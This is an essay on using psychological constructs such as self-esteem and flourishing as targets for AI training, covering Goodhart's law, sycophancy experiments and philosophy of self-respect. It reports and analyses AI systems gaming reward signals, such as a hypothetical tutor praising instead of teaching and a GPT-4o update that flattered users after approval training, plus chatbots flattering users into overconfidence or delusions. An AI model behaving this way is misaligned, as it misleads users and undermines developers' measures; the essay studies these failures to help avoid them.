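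Gloo calls the seven dimensions "empirically validated" and the questions "expert-curated". Researchers have tested VanderWeele's questions on people describing their own lives. Larroulet Philippi argued that validity depends on what a measurement is for, so those tests don't validate a language model's opinion of another model's advice. Language models also wrote many of the requests for advice. Hilliard and colleagues leave comparing the model judges with human experts to future work, ran each model through the benchmark only once and give no margins of error. Such omissions are common. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks, of which only 16 per cent included any statistical testing.

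Several of the judge's 25 questions require causal predictions, such as whether the advice would plausibly increase lasting well-being or strengthen supportive relationships. Nobody checked these predictions against what happened to people who took the advice. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that checking them would take a long-term study.

### Thirty-three constructs

The Human Potential Index depends on psychology even more heavily. Courtney Bigony, who has a master's degree in applied positive psychology, created it with the psychologists Jeff Smith and Scott Barry Kaufman. It began as an attempt to improve on employee engagement surveys, and in 2022 they released it for technology companies to check whether their products help people thrive. In *Toward an Empirical Science of AI Character*, Bigony now proposes using it to shape the character of AI models. The index covers 33 constructs,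 each with statements from a validated questionnaire and a sign to look for in an AI's behaviour. Companies could use the signs to grade training data and follow users over time to see how they fare.

Bigony's *Empowering Tech Creators to Unlock Human Potential at Scale* lists self-esteem, self-compassion, a personal growth mindset and self-regulation, and researchers dispute the benefits or the measurement of each. It also lists hope, optimism, gratitude and positive identity, and people with a generally positive outlook will probably score high on most of these.

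This overlap could distort a total score. Suppose that all 33 constructs count equally and ten of them mostly reflect a positive outlook. An AI that improved users' outlook by one standard deviation, and nothing else, could raise their average score by about .30 of a standard deviation (10/33). An AI that improved their health by the same amount would raise it by only .03 (1/33). Companies that adjusted a model to raise the total would therefore mostly be training it to improve users' outlook.

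The signs in the AI's behaviour need their own validation. Psychologists may have good evidence that a questionnaire measures how hopeful people are, but that doesn't show that a hopeful-sounding reply gives anyone hope. Such a reply might irritate a user who has just lost a job. Bigony says that neither she nor anyone she can cite knows of a test that has shown whether an AI trained on this or any similar framework improves its users' flourishing.

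### Early signs of later well-being

Laukkonen and colleagues would rather measure changes in people than the quality of an AI's answers. They want researchers to follow users for long enough to see whether the users become more independent, skilled and resilient, or merely dependent on the AI. They also suggest short-term signs, because such studies are slow. These signs come from self-determination theory, which holds that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness (connection with others). An immediate change in a user's sense of these three would serve as a proxy for later well-being.

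The proposal assumes that making people feel competent will benefit them in the long run. People who feel competent may do better later, but developers need to know whether an AI that produces this feeling will make them better off. A tutor could make a pupil feel competent by giving her easy problems, for example, and this might not help her later. The long-term studies of self-esteem also had difficulty establishing causation.

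Laukkonen and colleagues propose a better target, scaffolded success, in which the AI helps someone finish a task while teaching them the skills to do it alone. A developer can test an AI tutor for this by giving the pupil new problems to solve without it. If she solves them, the tutor has taught her something, whether or not self-determination theory is correct.

They also suggest, by analogy with psychology, that an AI that aims at flourishing might avoid flattery and manipulation without needing a separate rule against each. Psychologists concentrated on illness for much of the twentieth century, but later research found that building people's strengths can reduce psychiatric symptoms too. The suggestion about AI may be true, but studies of patients can't show it. Researchers would have to train some models to promote flourishing and others only to avoid harm, and compare how they behave.

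The proposals and documents depend on psychology to very different degrees:

| Specification | Does psychology name the target? | Does it score the target? | Does it justify the target causally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics calculator | Yes, but Sweeney redefines self-esteem | No, he chose the weights by feel | Yes, self-esteem is supposed to improve experiences |
| Claude's constitution (well-being passages) | Loosely | No | Only through common wisdom |
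| Model Spec (passages on users' interests) | Hardly | No | Hardly |
| Flourishing AI Benchmark | Yes, in most dimensions | Partly, through a language model's judgement | Partly, for finances and faith |
| Human Potential Index | Yes, 33 times | Yes | Yes |
| Positive Alignment | Loosely, since users should help define flourishing | Yes, in its suggested measures | Yes, for the short-term signs |

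### Scales against intuition

People who want more psychology in AI have a reasonable case. Bigony argues that what kind of AI character supports flourishing is not a matter of opinion, because psychologists have spent decades developing questionnaires and running randomized trials. Bigony guesses that ideas about well-being already shape Claude, but as philosophy rather than science.

Laukkonen and colleagues add that developers can't avoid value judgements by focusing on safety. A model that refuses to help build a bomb but helps run a factory farm more efficiently already reflects a moral judgement. Training models on user preferences doesn't solve the problem either, since people may prefer flattery to the truth and quick answers to understanding.

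Measurement also makes mistakes easier to find. Scheirer and Kraut could find fault with school self-esteem programmes only because other researchers had measured the results. If schools had aimed only to be a positive presence in children's lives, it would have been much harder to show that they were failing.

But being able to measure a quality well isn't a reason to increase it. The reliability of Rosenberg's scale never showed that schools should try to raise pupils' scores. The randomized trials that Bigony mentions are more relevant, because they can show that a programme helps people. They still don't show that an AI will help people by increasing the quality the programme is named after.

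The proponents also admit that they are trying to measure something people disagree about. Laukkonen and colleagues call the goal of aligning AI with flourishing "currently poorly-defined", because societies differ about what a good life is. They describe four families of theories, which define a good life as happiness, getting what one wants, having certain objective goods, or developing one's abilities and virtues, but decline to choose one. They warn that a system built on a fixed idea of what is good for people will quickly become oppressive. Hilliard and colleagues concede that the importance of their dimensions may vary between cultures, that their judges learned mainly from English text, and that their target of 90 points is somewhat arbitrary.

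The goal can be useful even though people disagree about its definition. Doctors treat broken legs without agreeing on a definition of health. Under all four theories, losing friends or being lied to about a serious illness is usually bad for a person, though for different reasons. Most of the examples in Claude's constitution are of this kind. The theories give different answers to questions such as whether a contented man who has given up his ambitions is flourishing. A single score depends on how these questions are answered, but it doesn't show that any choice was made.

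Laukkonen and colleagues want future versions of the companies' documents to specify which dimensions of well-being a model should support and how to balance competing ideas of a good life. That would make the documents easier to criticize and test, but it would also tie them more closely to the psychology of their time. A company listing those dimensions in 1990 would very likely have included self-esteem.

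## What happens when an AI is rewarded for raising self-esteem

Nobody can observe self-esteem directly, so a company that makes it a value target has to reward something it can record, such as questionnaire scores or users' ratings of how a conversation made them feel. Training then favours whatever raises those numbers, which for the AI tutor may be praise rather than teaching.

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) describes four ways a measure can diverge from the goal it stands for.

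### Four ways a measure can fail

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the developer tries 100 versions of the tutor on a few pupils each and keeps the one with the largest gains in self-esteem scores. That version is probably good, but luck probably raised its score too. If luck and real differences contribute equally to the variation in results, about half of the winner's lead over the average version will disappear when more pupils use it. Every imperfect measure has this problem, though picking the winner is still sensible.

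Extremal Goodhart happens when a measure goes beyond the range in which researchers studied it. If most pupils in the research scored between 15 and 25 on Rosenberg's scale, their results are weak evidence about a pupil who reaches 30 after a year of constant praise. The benefits might level off at 20, or a score of 30 might usually reflect conceit.

In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the measure. If schools buy whichever tutor raises scores most, a company can win contracts by coaching pupils on how to answer the questionnaire. Manheim and Garrabrant use the possibly legendary example of the British in colonial India, who offered a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras to collect it.

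Causal Goodhart is the most important kind of Goodhart's law for self-esteem. It occurs when a measure correlates with the goal, but raising the measure doesn't advance the goal. A school that admitted pupils with high self-esteem would get slightly better students on average, because self-esteem correlates with marks, but raising the self-esteem of its existing pupils might not improve their marks at all.

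The tutor could cause this failure by changing the score directly, for example by teaching pupils which boxes to tick. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher who changes grades without anyone learning more. The tutor could also act on a step between skill and self-esteem. If it sets easy problems, pupils get right answers and feel competent without gaining the skill.

Causal Goodhart can occur even when the theory is correct. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who knows exactly how wind speed varies across a region, but builds so many windmills that they slow the wind and make the prediction wrong.

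Language models can fail in a similar way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of an automatic judge that scores answers for quality. Informative answers tend to be both good and long, so the judge may come to reward length. Selecting answers by its scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

### Teaching, praise and the score

Suppose an hour of teaching raises a pupil's skill by 2 points and, because pupils like getting better at things, raises reported self-esteem by 1. An hour of praise raises reported self-esteem by 2 but doesn't change skill.

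The developer first looks at records from ordinary classrooms, where teachers differ a lot in how much they teach and very little in how much they praise. If the standard deviation is two hours a week for teaching and half an hour for praise, and teaching time is unrelated to praise time, skill and reported self-esteem correlate at .89. The developer concludes that self-esteem is an excellent proxy for learning and rewards the tutor for raising it. The tutor has ten hours a week with each pupil.

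| Hours of teaching | Hours of praise | Gain in skill | Gain in reported self-esteem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

The reward is highest when the tutor only praises and the pupil learns nothing. Each hour moved from teaching to praise raises self-esteem by one point and lowers skill by two, so the correlation between self-esteem and skill is −1 across the tutor's options. The records were accurate, but the tutor changes the amount of praise, which hardly varied in the classrooms where the records were collected.

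The damage depends on whether praise takes time away from teaching. If the tutor can add praise to a full ten hours of lessons, the pupil still gains 20 points of skill, and the extra self-esteem is useless for learning. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. The strong law applies if the tutor has only ten hours for both praise and lessons.

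Even if self-esteem did improve learning, the developer would do better to reward the tutor for raising skill than for raising self-esteem, unless the effect was very large. If each point of self-esteem added 0.1 of a point of skill, an hour of praise would add 0.2 points of skill and an hour of teaching would add 2.1.

Adding a skill test to the reward helps only if the test has enough weight. If a point of skill is worth *w* points of self-esteem, an hour of teaching earns 1 + 2*w* and an hour of praise earns 2, so teaching earns more when *w* is above 0.5. At 0.4, the tutor would still spend all its time on praise, even though its developer could truthfully say that the reward included learning.

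### Inflated praise and children

The model relies on the assumption that praise at least makes pupils feel better about themselves. Research on children suggests that the effect depends on the child and on how strong the praise is.

In an experiment that Eddie Brummelman and his colleagues published in 2014, children copied a painting and then received a note that supposedly came from a professional painter. Some notes called the drawing beautiful, some inflated the praise to "incredibly beautiful", and some contained no praise. The children then chose what to copy next, from easy pictures to hard ones that would teach them more. Inflated praise made children with low self-esteem less willing to try the hard pictures and children with high self-esteem more willing. Brummelman's team also found that adults give inflated praise more often to children with low self-esteem, presumably because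 they think those children need it.

A later virtual-reality experiment, *Parental praise and children’s exploration*, partly supports this result. Children with lower self-esteem explored more after modest praise than after no praise, but inflated praise did not have this effect. Unexpectedly, modest praise made children with higher self-esteem explore less, though the researchers note that an earlier study had found something similar. A tutor that praised everyone in the same way would therefore discourage some pupils from exploring.

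Inflated praise may backfire partly because children infer from it what the adult expects. *You did incredibly well!* reports that teachers gave more inflated praise to pupils from poorer backgrounds than to equally successful pupils from richer ones. The researchers then asked 63 children aged 10 to 13 to read about two pupils who each got seven out of ten questions right but received different praise from the teacher. Inflated praise could make a pupil seem less clever, though more hardworking.

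Research summarized in *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) links praise for the person, such as an adult telling a child that she is brilliant, with self-worth that depends on success. It links praise for how the child worked with greater persistence.

Brummelman and his collaborators ran the experiments on inflated praise, so replications by other teams would be valuable. The experiments also measured what children did after a single episode, not their self-esteem after a year. Still, they give a developer reason to worry. Pupils with low self-esteem scores have the most room to rise, so a tutor rewarded for gains would probably praise them most heavily, even though inflated praise seems least likely to help them.

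### Flattering chatbots and their users

Experiments with adults show that flattery from an AI can change how people judge their own conduct. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or did not. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship.

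Two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel and read a single reply, had similar results. Cheng and colleagues also found that, in messages to the other person, three-quarters of participants who had received a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had received a flattering one.

People also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Telling them that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not weaken its effect on their judgement.

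These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference between the groups may have come from criticism making people humbler rather than flattery making them surer of themselves. In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people rated a flattering chatbot much higher than a neutral one for esteem support, meaning validation and recognition of the user's strengths (d = 0.73).

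In one study, feeling supported by a chatbot didn't make people rate themselves much higher. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. At the end, users of the flattering chatbot did not rate themselves significantly higher relative to the average person than users of the neutral one did (d = 0.06). But a developer who asked users after each conversation whether the AI had recognized their strengths would have judged the flattering chatbot a great success.

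*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result from three experiments with 3,285 people. Brief political conversations with flattering chatbots made people more certain of their opinions and more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which some people discussed gun control with a chatbot told to affirm their views and others chatted about cats and dogs.

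The two findings may be compatible. Rathje and colleagues studied brief conversations, and the lift might fade within days. A chatbot that agrees with people's politics may also raise their opinion of their own intelligence more than one that approves of their decision to skip the gym. With about 340 people in each group, Ibrahim and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of 0.1.

None of these self-ratings measures global self-esteem. Believing that one is cleverer than average is closer to narcissistic superiority than to Rosenberg's idea of feeling good enough, and being sure that one was right in a quarrel is a judgement about a single episode. The experiments therefore show that flattery can quickly change some of people's self-evaluations and make them less willing to apologize. They only suggest that an AI could raise global self-esteem, or that doing so would have the same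 bad effects.

### Approval as a reward

These experiments also used chatbots deliberately made to flatter people, so they don't show whether training by itself would lead a system to flatter. The best evidence on that comes from systems that companies trained on users' approval.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because it flattered users too much. OpenAI later said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Rewarding the model for users' approval was enough to produce the flattery, even though nobody had told it to raise their self-esteem.

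Chatbots still flatter users, though more mildly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) attributes their enthusiasm partly to training on human ratings. In its opening example, Gemini 3 Pro called a user's proposal for a paper on sycophantic AI "a strong, timely, and high-impact research topic."

Vennemeyer and colleagues measured praise separately from agreement, which earlier tests had mostly not done. They scored how much praise each reply contained, estimated how much the user's contribution deserved, and counted only the excess. By this measure, praise was excessive in 12 per cent of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15 per cent from GPT-5.4, 29 per cent from Qwen3 30B and 32 per cent from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

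Excessive praise depended much more on the subject than on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 0.3 per cent of replies about chemistry and 42 per cent of replies about moral reasoning. GPT-5.4 did so in 54 per cent of replies about moral reasoning. An algebra tutor may therefore flatter less than one that helps with essays, because algebra has right answers. But these models were not rewarded for raising self-esteem, and such a reward would encourage flattery in algebra too.

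Users' ratings can also penalize honesty. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions. It answered correctly 82 per cent of the time when told to put accuracy first, 60 per cent with no special instructions, and 9 per cent when told to flatter. Yet people who discussed politics or emails with the accuracy-first version found it less respectful and less satisfying than the other versions.

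Naveed and Fain did not find that people preferred the deliberately flattering versions to the ordinary one, so more flattery may not always win more approval. The quality of people's finished emails didn't differ detectably between versions either. But each version had only about 50 users per study, so the studies could have missed small differences.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) documents the most extreme flattery, in conversations where users became caught up in delusions. The chatbots ascribed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5 per cent of their messages. These were selected cases, so they don't show how often ordinary users receive such messages or whether the flattery caused the delusions.

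### Changing standards

A self-esteem score depends on a person's standards as well as on how well they are doing. James's definition implies that the tutor could raise a pupil's score by getting the pupil to expect less of herself, even if her marks don't change.

This is a problem for any system that spends a long time with people. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) argues that alignment research has usually assumed that people's goals are stable and independent of the AI, but that long contact with an AI can change people's goals, judgement and even identity. The developer would then be measuring the tutor's success by judgements that the tutor can change.

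Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, add that asking people what they want can change what they want, since their answers depend on how the question is framed. The monthly questionnaire might change self-esteem in the same way. A pupil who is asked every month whether she is a failure may start to wonder if she is.

Ibrahim and colleagues found signs of a shift in standards after three weeks. Users of the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their contact with other people than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent about as much time with others. Much of the difference was statistically associated with how close the chatbot came to other people in making users feel understood. Praise could have a similar effect. After months of hearing from an AI tutor that her work is amazing, a pupil may take a teacher's "good" as criticism,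 and feel better with the tutor but worse at school.

Good teaching also changes a pupil's standards. A violin pupil who learns to hear that she is out of tune may think less of her playing just as it starts to improve. In the praise model, such teaching would lower her reported self-esteem, so a tutor rewarded for that score would get the most reward by not training her ear.

Kanwal and Tran accept some influence on what people value, since schools and parents exert it deliberately. Among other conditions, they require that people endorse the changes on reflection. This condition is reasonable but hard to check, because the tutor may also have shaped the standards a pupil uses when she reflects.

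A developer can at least find out whether the pupils' standards have changed. Each month the pupils could rate both themselves and an imaginary pupil who always gets 60 marks. If a girl whose marks haven't changed raises her rating of herself from 5 to 7 and her rating of the imaginary pupil by the same amount, her standards have probably changed and her view of her own abilities has not.

### Telling encouragement from flattery

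A tutor can still be warm. A pupil who has failed twice may give up unless somebody points out that her method was right and she made one slip. If she underrates herself, an accurate account of her work will also raise her self-esteem. The virtual-reality experiment suggests that modest praise can help children like her.

Encouragement of this kind depends on the work, whereas flattery would change little if the work were worse. A developer can test for the difference by giving the tutor a good essay and a poor one from the same imaginary pupil and comparing the praise. Naveed and Fain used another test, in which they showed a model the same piece of work and varied whether the user claimed to have written it, which shouldn't affect an honest tutor's verdict.

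Praise also becomes less informative the less it depends on the quality of the work. Suppose that half of a pupil's answers are good, and that the tutor praises 90 per cent of the good ones and 80 per cent of the poor ones. When it praises an answer, the chance that the answer is good is .45 / (.45 + .40), or 53 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent for any answer. If it praised only 20 per cent of the poor answers, the chance would be .45 / (.45 + .10), or 82 per cent, and a doubtful pupil would have much better reason to believe the praise.

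Discounting what the tutor says may not fully protect pupils who know that it flatters. In the simulations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), perfectly rational users who knew that a chatbot might be sycophantic were misled much less often than naive ones, but some still formed false beliefs, and real children are likely to do worse than these simulated users.

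An enthusiastic tone is a poor indicator of flattery, since a tutor can be cheerful and still tell a pupil that her answer is wrong. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots designed to be more or less sycophantic. The two kinds differed much more in how uncritically they seemed to agree (d = 2.17) than in how excited they seemed (d = 0.46).

How much praise a pupil deserves is partly a matter of opinion. When Vennemeyer and colleagues asked two experienced schoolteachers to identify excessive praise, the teachers agreed only moderately with each other, and somewhat less with the researchers. The researchers' formula also allows more praise for someone who does better than expected, so a five-year-old may deserve praise for a sum that would earn an engineer none. This is sensible for a five-year-old, but if the tutor has low expectations of a twelve-year-old and praises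 her for an easy success, she may infer those low expectations from the praise.

So the developer should also look at what pupils do after the tutor encourages them. Effective encouragement should make them more willing to try harder problems and better at solving them without the tutor. If a pupil's self-esteem score rises while she keeps choosing easy problems, the developer has good reason to suspect that the tutor is flattering her.

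## What remains of a value when its supporting theory fails

Suppose the tutor's developer comes to accept that self-esteem hardly improves marks. Should the tutor stop promoting it? The general argument for stopping runs as follows:

1. A system promotes a construct because, according to a theory, the construct produces some good.
2. The theory is false, or the effect is negligible.
3. There is no other reason to promote the construct.
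4. So the system should stop promoting it.

The conclusion follows if promoting the construct takes up resources, such as lesson time. But people often leave out the third premise and infer from the theory's failure alone that the quality is worthless.

An example in Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, shows why this is too quick. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. You no longer have justification for the belief, but you shouldn't conclude that it is false. (One species of baobab is native to Australia.) Similarly, the developer has lost a reason to promote self-esteem but has not gained a reason against promoting it.

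### How small an effect counts as failure

Researchers still disagree about whether self-esteem's small association with later marks is causal. The second premise is that such an effect is negligible, which depends on what else the tutor could do with the time.

Suppose the tutor's praise would add 0.75 to a pupil's mark if the whole association were causal and nothing otherwise, and the developer puts the chance that it is causal at one in three. The expected gain is 0.25 of a mark. Five minutes of praise a week for 36 weeks takes three hours. If an hour of extra algebra adds 0.1 of a mark, those three hours would have added 0.3, so the praise isn't worthwhile. If one minute of praise a week has the same effect, it is worthwhile, because the algebra it replaces would have added only 0.06 of a mark.

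How much evidence the developer needs also depends on the consequences of being wrong. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, describes a view that Richard Rudner proposed in the 1950s and Heather Douglas revived. On this view, fairly little evidence that a drug causes heart attacks is enough to accept that it does, because missing the danger would be so serious. Philosophers still dispute whether moral considerations belong in science in this way, but a developer deciding whether to release a tutor can hardly avoid them. Inflated praise seems to put some struggling pupils off difficult work, so the developer should stop it on modest evidence of harm. Modest evidence of benefit should be enough to keep accurate encouragement, which is unlikely to hurt anyone.

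A theory can also fail for one outcome and hold for another. Self-esteem's association with later depression is about twice as strong as its association with later marks, though researchers dispute that too. A developer who promoted self-esteem to prevent depression would therefore have more reason to continue than one who promoted it to improve marks. But a developer who switches to depression only after marks have failed to improve is relying on a new theory, which needs its own test.

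### Instrumental and intrinsic value

Money has instrumental value, because people want it for what it buys. Friendship probably has both instrumental and intrinsic value. If a study found that having friends doesn't make people live longer, few people would drop their friends.

One way to test whether self-esteem has intrinsic value is to compare two imaginary women whose marks, careers, health and friendships are the same throughout their lives. One thinks she is as good as anyone else, and the other thinks she is worthless. Most people would say that the second woman has a worse life. Perhaps this is only because feeling worthless is unpleasant, in which case self-esteem is still a means to happiness. Either way, there is a reason to care about her self-esteem that studies of schoolwork could not refute.

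This reason doesn't support everything that raises a self-esteem score. It is a strong reason to help someone who despises herself, but a much weaker one to raise a contented pupil's score from 22 to 28. It doesn't support conceit, since hardly anyone thinks it is good in itself for a boy to overestimate how well he sings.

### Rawls on self-respect

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), his book on how a society should distribute rights, opportunities and wealth, the philosopher John Rawls calls self-respect perhaps the most important "primary good", meaning something that rational people want whatever else they want. He defines self-respect as a secure conviction that one's plan of life is worth carrying out, together with confidence in one's ability to carry it out. Rawls used "self-respect" and "self-esteem" interchangeably in the book, as Stark (2012) points out in *Rawlsian Self-Respect*.

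Stark finds that Rawls treats self-respect as good in itself, and not only as a primary good, a means to people's ends. If it were only a means, Rawls's claim might be as vulnerable to psychological findings as the developer's, since people who doubt their plans may carry them out just as well. When Rawls explains why laws shouldn't give some citizens fewer liberties than others, he objects that unequal liberties would publicly mark those citizens as inferior and humiliate them. He doesn't add that they would then be less likely to achieve their aims. On this reading, institutions wrong people by encouraging them to think their contribution doesn't matter, whatever happens afterwards.

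Many critics think that Rawls confuses the belief that one's plan of life is worthwhile, which people need in order to pursue it, with the sense of being an equal citizen, which equal rights help to support. A man can know that his vote counts as much as anyone's and still think his life's work is pointless. Stark replies that Rawls has a single attitude in mind, the belief that what one contributes to society matters. A cook with this belief doesn't have to think that cooking is better than selling houses, only that it is worth doing. Nir Eyal, by contrast, argues in *‘Perhaps the most important primary good’* that correcting the confusion would commit Rawls to illiberal policies.

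### Darwall's two kinds of self-respect

Stephen Darwall's 1977 article "Two Kinds of Respect" separates attitudes that Rawls conflated. *Three Kinds of Self-Respect in Rawls* (Crego, 2022) explains Darwall's distinction in detail. Recognition self-respect means giving proper weight to the fact that one is a person, for example by objecting when others violate one's rights. Everyone is equally entitled to it. Appraisal self-respect is a favourable judgement of one's own character and conduct. It comes in degrees, and not everyone deserves it. Darwall distinguishes both from self-esteem, which can rest on things that have little to do with conduct, such as good looks.

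The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person may get as much self-esteem from successful thuggery as from honesty, depending on the company they keep. It also describes a woman who considers herself a lesser sort of being, whose interests count for less than other people's. If self-respect is objective, she lacks recognition self-respect even if she is sure her view is right.

Rosenberg's scale adds appraisal self-respect and recognition self-respect into a single total. A pupil caught cheating in an exam should lose some appraisal self-respect but no recognition self-respect, and we can't tell from her total whether that has happened.

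### A right to conditions and a duty to raise scores

As Crego notes, Rawls later clarified that the primary good is the social bases of self-respect, not the attitude itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these bases include equal political rights, access to the resources people need for their plans, and associations in which others affirm what they do. A government can't guarantee that people will think well of themselves, though it can guarantee everyone a vote.

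A right to these conditions is very different from a duty to raise self-esteem scores. Smelser reported that Black children had higher self-esteem in segregated schools, which would count in favour of those schools if the duty were to raise scores. A right to the social bases of self-respect would still count against them, because segregation publicly treats some children as inferior, whatever they think of themselves.

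Flattery can also raise scores without improving anyone's conditions. A pupil may have every social basis of self-respect and still have a low score because she is temperamentally gloomy or disappointed in her own behaviour. She may need help, but nobody has violated her rights.

A duty to respect pupils would require the tutor to answer a slow pupil's questions as carefully as a quick one's, never mock a mistake, and explain its marking so that pupils can challenge it. None of this depends on whether self-esteem improves algebra. Rawls was writing about a society's main institutions, and homework software isn't obviously one of them, though it would come closer if the state required every school to use it. Designers would still need some psychology, or at least local knowledge, because a remark that humiliates pupils in one country may be ordinary teasing in another.

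The premise that there is no other reason to promote self-esteem is therefore false if "self-esteem" means recognition self-respect or freedom from self-contempt. The premise is much more plausible if "self-esteem" means a high score on a questionnaire, which the developer rewards the tutor for. The developer should stop rewarding the tutor for higher scores, but this is no reason to treat pupils with less respect.

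### Whether the word keeps its referent

The argument also assumes that "self-esteem" refers to the same thing in the theory as in the tutor's instructions. Some terms from failed theories still refer to real things, while others never did.

For centuries educated Europeans believed that water was an element. When chemists showed in the 1780s that it was a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, nobody concluded that water didn't exist, because people had used the word for the stuff in rivers and wells, and that stuff was still there. Phlogiston, by contrast, was a term chemists had introduced for the substance that burning things give off. When they found that burning things combine with oxygen instead, there was nothing left that the term could refer to.

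Jade illustrates a third possibility. The word covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike but differ in chemical composition. Someone who asks for jade is asking for something real, but a chemist can't say much about it without knowing which mineral it is.

If "self-esteem" simply means how people value themselves, it exists whether or not it improves marks, just as water existed whatever chemists believed about it. Some Californians around 1990 seem to have used the word for whatever protects people against crime, drug abuse and failure at school. In that sense it resembles phlogiston, which turned out not to exist, since probably no single quality does all that. Evidence that people with the same high score can be secure or conceited suggests that the term also resembles "jade", which names two different minerals. A developer with a target like that should find out which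 part was worth wanting, rather than keep or drop the whole.

The comparison also shows how a developer could defend self-esteem as a target unfairly, by arguing that everyone deserves to feel like an equal while still rewarding the tutor for pupils' belief that they are good at things. That argument supports a different quality from the one being rewarded.

### Goals defined in a discarded model

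An AI system can face the same problem when its ontology, its model of what exists, changes. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines a machine that understands classical physics and is meant to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The machine then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and can no longer tell which states of the world satisfy its goal. An ontological crisis occurs when a goal that made sense in the old ontology has no clear meaning in the new one.

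De Blanc proposes matching each state in the new model to the state or states it most resembles in the old model, and giving it their value. If U is the agent's old value function and φ maps new states to old ones, the value of a new state s is U(φ(s)). When the match is uncertain, the agent averages the values of the possible matches.

A good translation between the old and new models preserves predictions. If the agent translates its present state into the old model, predicts there what an action will do, and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts. The same should work in the other direction, and the two models should agree about what the agent will observe.

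In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can tell when it is at either end, but the squares in between look alike. Then it learns the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best translation a simple search program found. The last column applies the same translation to a different goal, standing in the third of the original four squares.

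| Square in the new model | Square in the old model | Value if the goal is the right-hand end | Value if the goal is the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent that wanted the right-hand end still goes there, as most people would expect. The agent that wanted the third square would go to the fourth, which is now next to the right-hand end. Whether that is correct depends on why anybody wanted it in the third square, and the translation doesn't include that reason.

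The same thing could happen with self-esteem. Suppose the tutor's old model sorts pupils into those with low and high self-esteem, and the tutor assigns these groups values of 0 and 1. Its new model sorts pupils into unsure, secure and conceited. If the old model predicts only questionnaire totals, secure and conceited pupils both translate into "high self-esteem", because both get high totals. The tutor would then value conceit as much as security. It could do better if the old model also predicted how pupils respond to criticism, since the two groups respond differently. But even a perfect translation preserves only what the tutor used to value, including any mistakes.

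A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of what the system observes, such as the boxes pupils tick. The boxes stay the same however much psychology changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the designer cares about changes in the world, the observed signal is only a proxy for them, and the agent may manipulate that signal.

De Blanc presents the translation method as a first attempt, and it is impractical for large models. It also assumes an agent with an explicit table of values, which a language model following a written instruction doesn't have. But if the developer replaces the model inside the tutor and keeps the same instruction, the new model may understand "self-esteem" differently without anyone having chosen how to translate the term.

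### Values that refer to people's own models

De Blanc's agent at least has a goal that its programmers wrote down. In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a harder case, in which the goal exists only in a person's head. People mostly value things they infer rather than observe directly, such as other people's happiness. Statisticians call these things latent variables, and psychological constructs are examples.

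Wentworth points out that people want the things themselves, not just the belief that they have them. A person who values the happiness of strangers wants the strangers to be happy, even if she never finds out. It is less clear what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts, which exist only in that person's model of the world. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's model.

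An AI can't avoid the problem by adopting the person's model, because that model may predict badly. If it uses a better model of its own, the thing the person values may not appear in it. Asking the person to rank outcomes doesn't solve the problem either. In Wentworth's example, a person shown pictures of possible worlds gives a low rank to those with mass graves in the news, and the AI may learn only that the person prefers genocides to go unreported.

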